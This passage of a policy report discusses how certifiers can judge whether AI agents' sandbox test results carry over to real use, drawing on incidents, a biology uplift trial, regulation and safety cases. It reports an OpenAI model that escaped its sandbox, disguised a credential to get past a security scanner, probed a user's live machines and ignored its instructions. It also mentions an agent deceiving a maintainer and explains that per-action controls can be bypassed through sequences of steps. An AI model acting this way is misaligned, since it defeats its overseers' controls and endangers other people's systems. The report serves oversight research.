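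The grades are invented, but any sealed test would leave the same gap in the evidence on whether its results carry over to real use. These test runs alone therefore show at most that, in 3,000 runs of 30 scenarios, this version, as configured, made no unauthorised login detectable from the records.

The certifier can make a stronger claim about real use by changing the system. Singh and colleagues point out that an independent control can enforce a limit even if nobody has verified the AI behind it. If all the agent's traffic passed through a gateway that allowed logins to only five approved services, the certifier could claim that the agent can't log in anywhere else. The evidence for that claim would come mainly from attacks on the gateway.

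The gateway would need its own evidence profile, and it must not depend on the agent. If it relies on the agent to label which requests are logins, a misbehaving agent can get past it. The gateway also does not stop the agent from misusing the five approved services.

### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to it, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused its use.

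In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results to a public code site, and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions, so the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner.

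The earlier tests had missed at least three things:

- **Persistence.** Older models stopped when they met a barrier, so tests designed around them gave little information about a model that keeps trying. If a certifier had ended each run after 30 minutes, it would not have seen the hour-long escape.
- **Sequences of actions.** OpenAI's controls approved or blocked one action at a time. The model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable.
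- **Forgotten instructions.** OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer.

OpenAI added a monitor that reviews all of the model's work on a task and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

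This is good evidence that the earlier tests were inadequate, but much weaker evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI gives no failure rates, chose the replayed cases from faults it already knew about, and graded the remaining faults itself. The model also doesn't always try the same thing again in a replay.

### Permissions, defences and other agents

An agent's sandbox accounts give it no access to real systems, but on the internet its permissions may reach further than anyone intended. In one of OpenAI's replays, the model noticed a missing resource and began exploring other live machines that belonged to its user. It also tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines. A certifier would never see this behaviour in a sandbox that contained only the machines needed for the task.

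Real attackers also try something else when an attack fails, whereas a hostile web page planted by the certifier stays the same however the agent reacts. AISI's specialists eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested, which suggests that testing with fixed attacks will underestimate what a determined person can do.

There is less evidence about active defenders. AISI's cyber ranges had no security team responding to intruders, so its results may overstate how well models would do against a well-defended company. The invented agent would also meet defenders, such as a supplier's security system that mistook it for an intruder and locked its account. The lockout could prevent harm, but it would also leave the agent stuck, and the OpenAI and AISI agents behaved worst when they were stuck. OpenAI's model treated the scanner as an obstacle to get round. The certifier should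 therefore include defences that wrongly block legitimate work and check whether the agent reports the problem.

Other agents can also change how an agent behaves, as the message board in the Hugging Face incident showed. Agents can affect each other even without communicating directly. OpenAI quickly withdrew its model's public submission, but other participants had already copied the method. When the company Prime Intellect later tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark, that model found the submission, used its discoveries and credited it. This was harmless, but an agent could pick up a bad method or a leaked password in the same way. A certifier that tests one agent at a time in a fresh environment removes this influence to keep the runs independent.

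After certification, changes to the agent are easier to handle than changes to its environment. The certificate can lapse when the developer changes the model or its tools, but nobody has to tell the certifier when a supplier redesigns its website or other companies release new agents.

### Human users and a laboratory trial

The people who use a system can make it more or less effective than its test scores suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly for biological risk. Leading models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and the study examined whether that ability would help beginners do practical laboratory work.

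A trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

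The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range around that estimate included no benefit.

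Participants were limited by more than the models' knowledge. They had trouble getting accurate answers for one task, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A certifier could not have learned any of this from a benchmark score, which is a lower bound on what the model can do. A beginner working with the model may achieve much less.

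The result is already dated because it covers models from mid-2025, and later models may help more. Hong and colleagues published it about six months after the last session. A certifier that required such a trial for every new version would usually get the results after the developer had replaced that version.

People could also make the invented agent less safe. When it stops and reports a missing login, a busy employee might paste an administrator's password into the chat. The certifier could test this with a few dozen customers' staff in the sandbox, which would take days instead of months. Singh and colleagues also warn that human supervisors can hide a system's failures by correcting them, so the records should separate what the agent did alone from what a person corrected.

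### How far off a simulation can be

OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations allow a rare comparison between a simulation and real use. Using these replays, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases where its rate changed by at least half. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in 7 of the 13.

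Some forecast rates were far off, one of them by a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers repeated the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, using real users' conversations with the model. The model and the conversations now matched real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment, such as a search tool that didn't behave like the real one. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been simulated perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

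This gives the certifier a reason to spend money on realistic tools before collecting more example tasks. A change of tasks may still matter, though. Conversations with GPT-5.4 were probably much like those with its predecessor, while the hypothetical agent would be moving from a closed company network to the open internet. The simulation also covered only the model's next reply, not days of independent work.

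### What driverless cars and medicines suggest

Regulators of driverless cars have had longer to deal with the gap between tests and use. Their fullest approach combines five kinds of evidence, and each has a rough counterpart for a software agent:

| Evidence for a car | What it adds | What it leaves open | Counterpart for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many controlled variations of traffic and weather | Errors in the simulated world | Runs in a sealed sandbox |
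| Track tests | The real vehicle, with its own sensors and brakes | Situations that nobody staged | Test accounts on real services |
| Road tests | Real traffic | Very rare events, and driving alone if a safety driver is present | Work on the internet with a person approving each consequential step |
| Audit | How the company designs, tests and repairs its cars | How the car behaves on a given road | Inspection of the developer's records and decisions |
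| In-service monitoring | Rare events and changes over time | Whatever the sensors miss | Live monitoring and incident reports |

Singh and colleagues illustrate the limits of simulation with a driving system that does very well in CARLA, a widely used simulator where testers can closely control traffic and weather. If nobody has measured the timing of the real hardware or compared the results with real roads, the claim that the car is safe in a city is weak. A test campaign might also include every kind of weather but never combine a hidden pedestrian with late braking.

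Road tests can't replace simulation either. They are too slow to reveal very rare failures, and engineers can't repeat a dangerous moment in traffic with one detail changed. The software certifier has an advantage here because it can often turn a failure on a real website into a sandbox scenario within a day.

Even tests on real people can miss a medicine's risks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects at least two well-controlled trials before it approves a drug. Yet according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of therapies for acute injuries, about a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, most often a new "black box" warning, the most prominent kind.

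The share depends on what counts as a safety action and on how the drug was approved. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster route. Of these, 36 (69%) later had some safety action, the first after a median of 2.2 years. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* found that 35 of 37 drugs gained at least one new warning. But many of these actions only added to a list of precautions, and the FDA withdrew only 2 of the 52 drugs for safety reasons, so most of the later findings changed how doctors used a drug without reversing its approval.

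Sandbox tests compare poorly with clinical trials because a sealed sandbox is closer to laboratory work. A clinical trial gives the actual drug to actual patients, so it is closer to a supervised trial on the real internet. But if somebody is watching for it, a fault in an agent that performs a million tasks a day could show up in an afternoon, while a fault in a drug could take years to show up in patients. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes how the FDA now puts more weight on evidence from after approval.

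### Real-world testing under Article 60

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets a developer test a high-risk system in real conditions before completing the usual check that it meets the Act's requirements. *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (Genicot and Moraes, 2025) sets out the conditions. The authority that supervises products on the market must approve a test plan. The test may last up to six months, with one possible extension of the same length. Participants must give informed consent. The authority may inspect without warning. The developer must report serious incidents and remains liable for damage.

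Such a test would involve real websites and real people, so it would give the invented agent's certifier some of the missing evidence on whether sandbox results carry over to real use. But the Act requires an exit report only for its regulatory sandboxes, not for tests under Article 60, so the certifier would have to demand the records itself. Genicot and Moraes also worry that developers will choose this route because it is faster and involves less supervision.

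It is doubtful whether the agent would qualify, because Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems and software maintenance may well fall outside that category. Genicot and Moraes, writing before the EU amended the Act in 2026, found that it did not specify whether developers may test other systems in this way outside a regulatory sandbox. Article 60a, one of the 2026 additions, lets member states allow similar tests for certain products that already have their own safety laws, but this wouldn't obviously help a software agent.

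Consent is a bigger obstacle than the legal category. A hospital can ask patients before it tries a diagnostic system on them, but the agent's developer can't know in advance which suppliers the agent will write to or which strangers it will submit code to. The open-source maintainer whom an AISI agent tried to deceive in July had not agreed to take part. The certifier could limit the trial to services and suppliers that have agreed, but they would know about the trial and might be more careful than usual.

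### Staged release and embedded evaluators

Staged release means giving wider access only after a review of the previous stage. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model is a good argument for it, because the company found the faults while few people were using the model and could still withdraw it.

The size of a stage determines what it can reveal and how much harm it does. Suppose the invented agent makes one unauthorised login in 10,000 tasks. In a first stage of 1,000 tasks a day for 30 days, there is about a 95% chance of at least one such login, and about three are expected. With a million tasks a day, there would be about 100 every day. The small stage would probably reveal the fault with much less harm, but about three account owners would still be affected.

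The certifier can reduce that harm by starting with reversible actions. The agent might first prepare changes without publishing them, then publish to the customer's own sites, and only later log in to outside services. Some actions are harder to reverse than they look. For example, OpenAI could close its model's public submission, but other people would still know the method.

Deploying a model inside the company first isn't a safe substitute for a sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. A developer's network contains source code, credentials and often the model itself. It might be safer to deploy a very capable agent first with a few outside customers who have little to steal.

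Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer for weeks or months, could see records from this internal stage that an outside certifier would miss. A certifier that tested only released products might never have learned about the paused model. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include models that a company uses only internally, for a similar reason. An embedded team could also check whether the developer reported every failure and whether staff went on to use the repaired version.

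The main risk is to evaluators' independence, because those who depend on a company for access, and perhaps hope to work there, may become reluctant to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties and requiring a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. Every additional person with access to an unreleased model is also a possible source of leaks. The teams working inside OpenAI started only this autumn, so it is too early to tell whether the arrangement finds more faults than outside testing.

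### Monitoring after approval

Of the remedies, only monitoring after approval shows how the agent behaves when it does the exact work its certificate allows, without a person approving each step. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the monitoring method to how fast each aspect of the system or company changes. Automated checks would run continuously on the system's behaviour and settings, a major release or serious incident would trigger a review, and aspects that change more slowly, such as the company's safety culture, would get a thorough assessment periodically.

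The monitor for the invented agent should follow whole tasks, since OpenAI found that checking single actions was not enough. It also needs to be able to pause the agent's work. An alert that reaches someone the next morning can help improve the agent, but it comes too late to protect the supplier whose account the agent entered overnight. OpenAI deliberately made its first monitor cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. The certifier should review such adjustments, because a developer under pressure from annoyed customers could easily make the monitor too lenient.

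Monitoring also creates a large store of sensitive material. The monitor may have to read a customer's emails, code and contracts to judge whether a login was authorised. The developer can reduce this store by deleting unflagged records after a short time, but it would then lose evidence of faults that nobody had yet learned to flag.

Someone outside the company also has to hear about the failures. California's Senate Bill 53 includes incident reporting, but the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others concludes that the state still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The certifier could receive the monitor's alerts directly, so that it doesn't have to rely on the developer's choice of what to report.

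### Combining the evidence in a safety case

None of these sources is enough alone, so the certifier needs a way to put them together. In a safety case, the developer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. For the invented agent, the main claim might be that it can work alone on five approved services with an acceptably low risk of unauthorised logins. The argument could have these parts:

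1. The gateway blocks logins to all other services. Specialists tried to get past it, and so did the agent itself, under orders.
2. On the approved services, the agent rarely tries to use an account that its task doesn't cover. The evidence is the sandbox runs, a supervised trial on the same services, and a comparison between the two.
3. If the agent does misuse an account, the monitor pauses it before it can do serious damage. The developer has tested this with staged violations.
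4. The agent that customers receive is the one that went through these tests.

In this case, the weakest-link rule applies to the fourth part. Strong evidence elsewhere can't make up for weak evidence there, because the main claim fails if customers receive a different agent. The second and third parts can partly compensate for each other, because a good monitor makes an occasional attempt less dangerous. This works only if the two parts fail for different reasons. If the agent misuses an account because a false web page led it to treat the login as authorised, a monitor that relies on the same page will let it continue.

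A safety case could do harm by making a poor set of tests look convincing. The developer usually writes it, can leave out unfavorable evidence, and may produce hundreds of pages that few people have time to check. The certifier should therefore pay reviewers to look for ways the main claim could be false, and give them access to the original logs.

If the reviewers find a counterexample, the stated assumptions help them trace which results it affects. Suppose the supervised trial includes an unauthorised login that the sandbox's monitors would have missed. This is a fault in observability, so every clean run that relied on those monitors is in doubt, but the gateway tests are unaffected if they used separate records.
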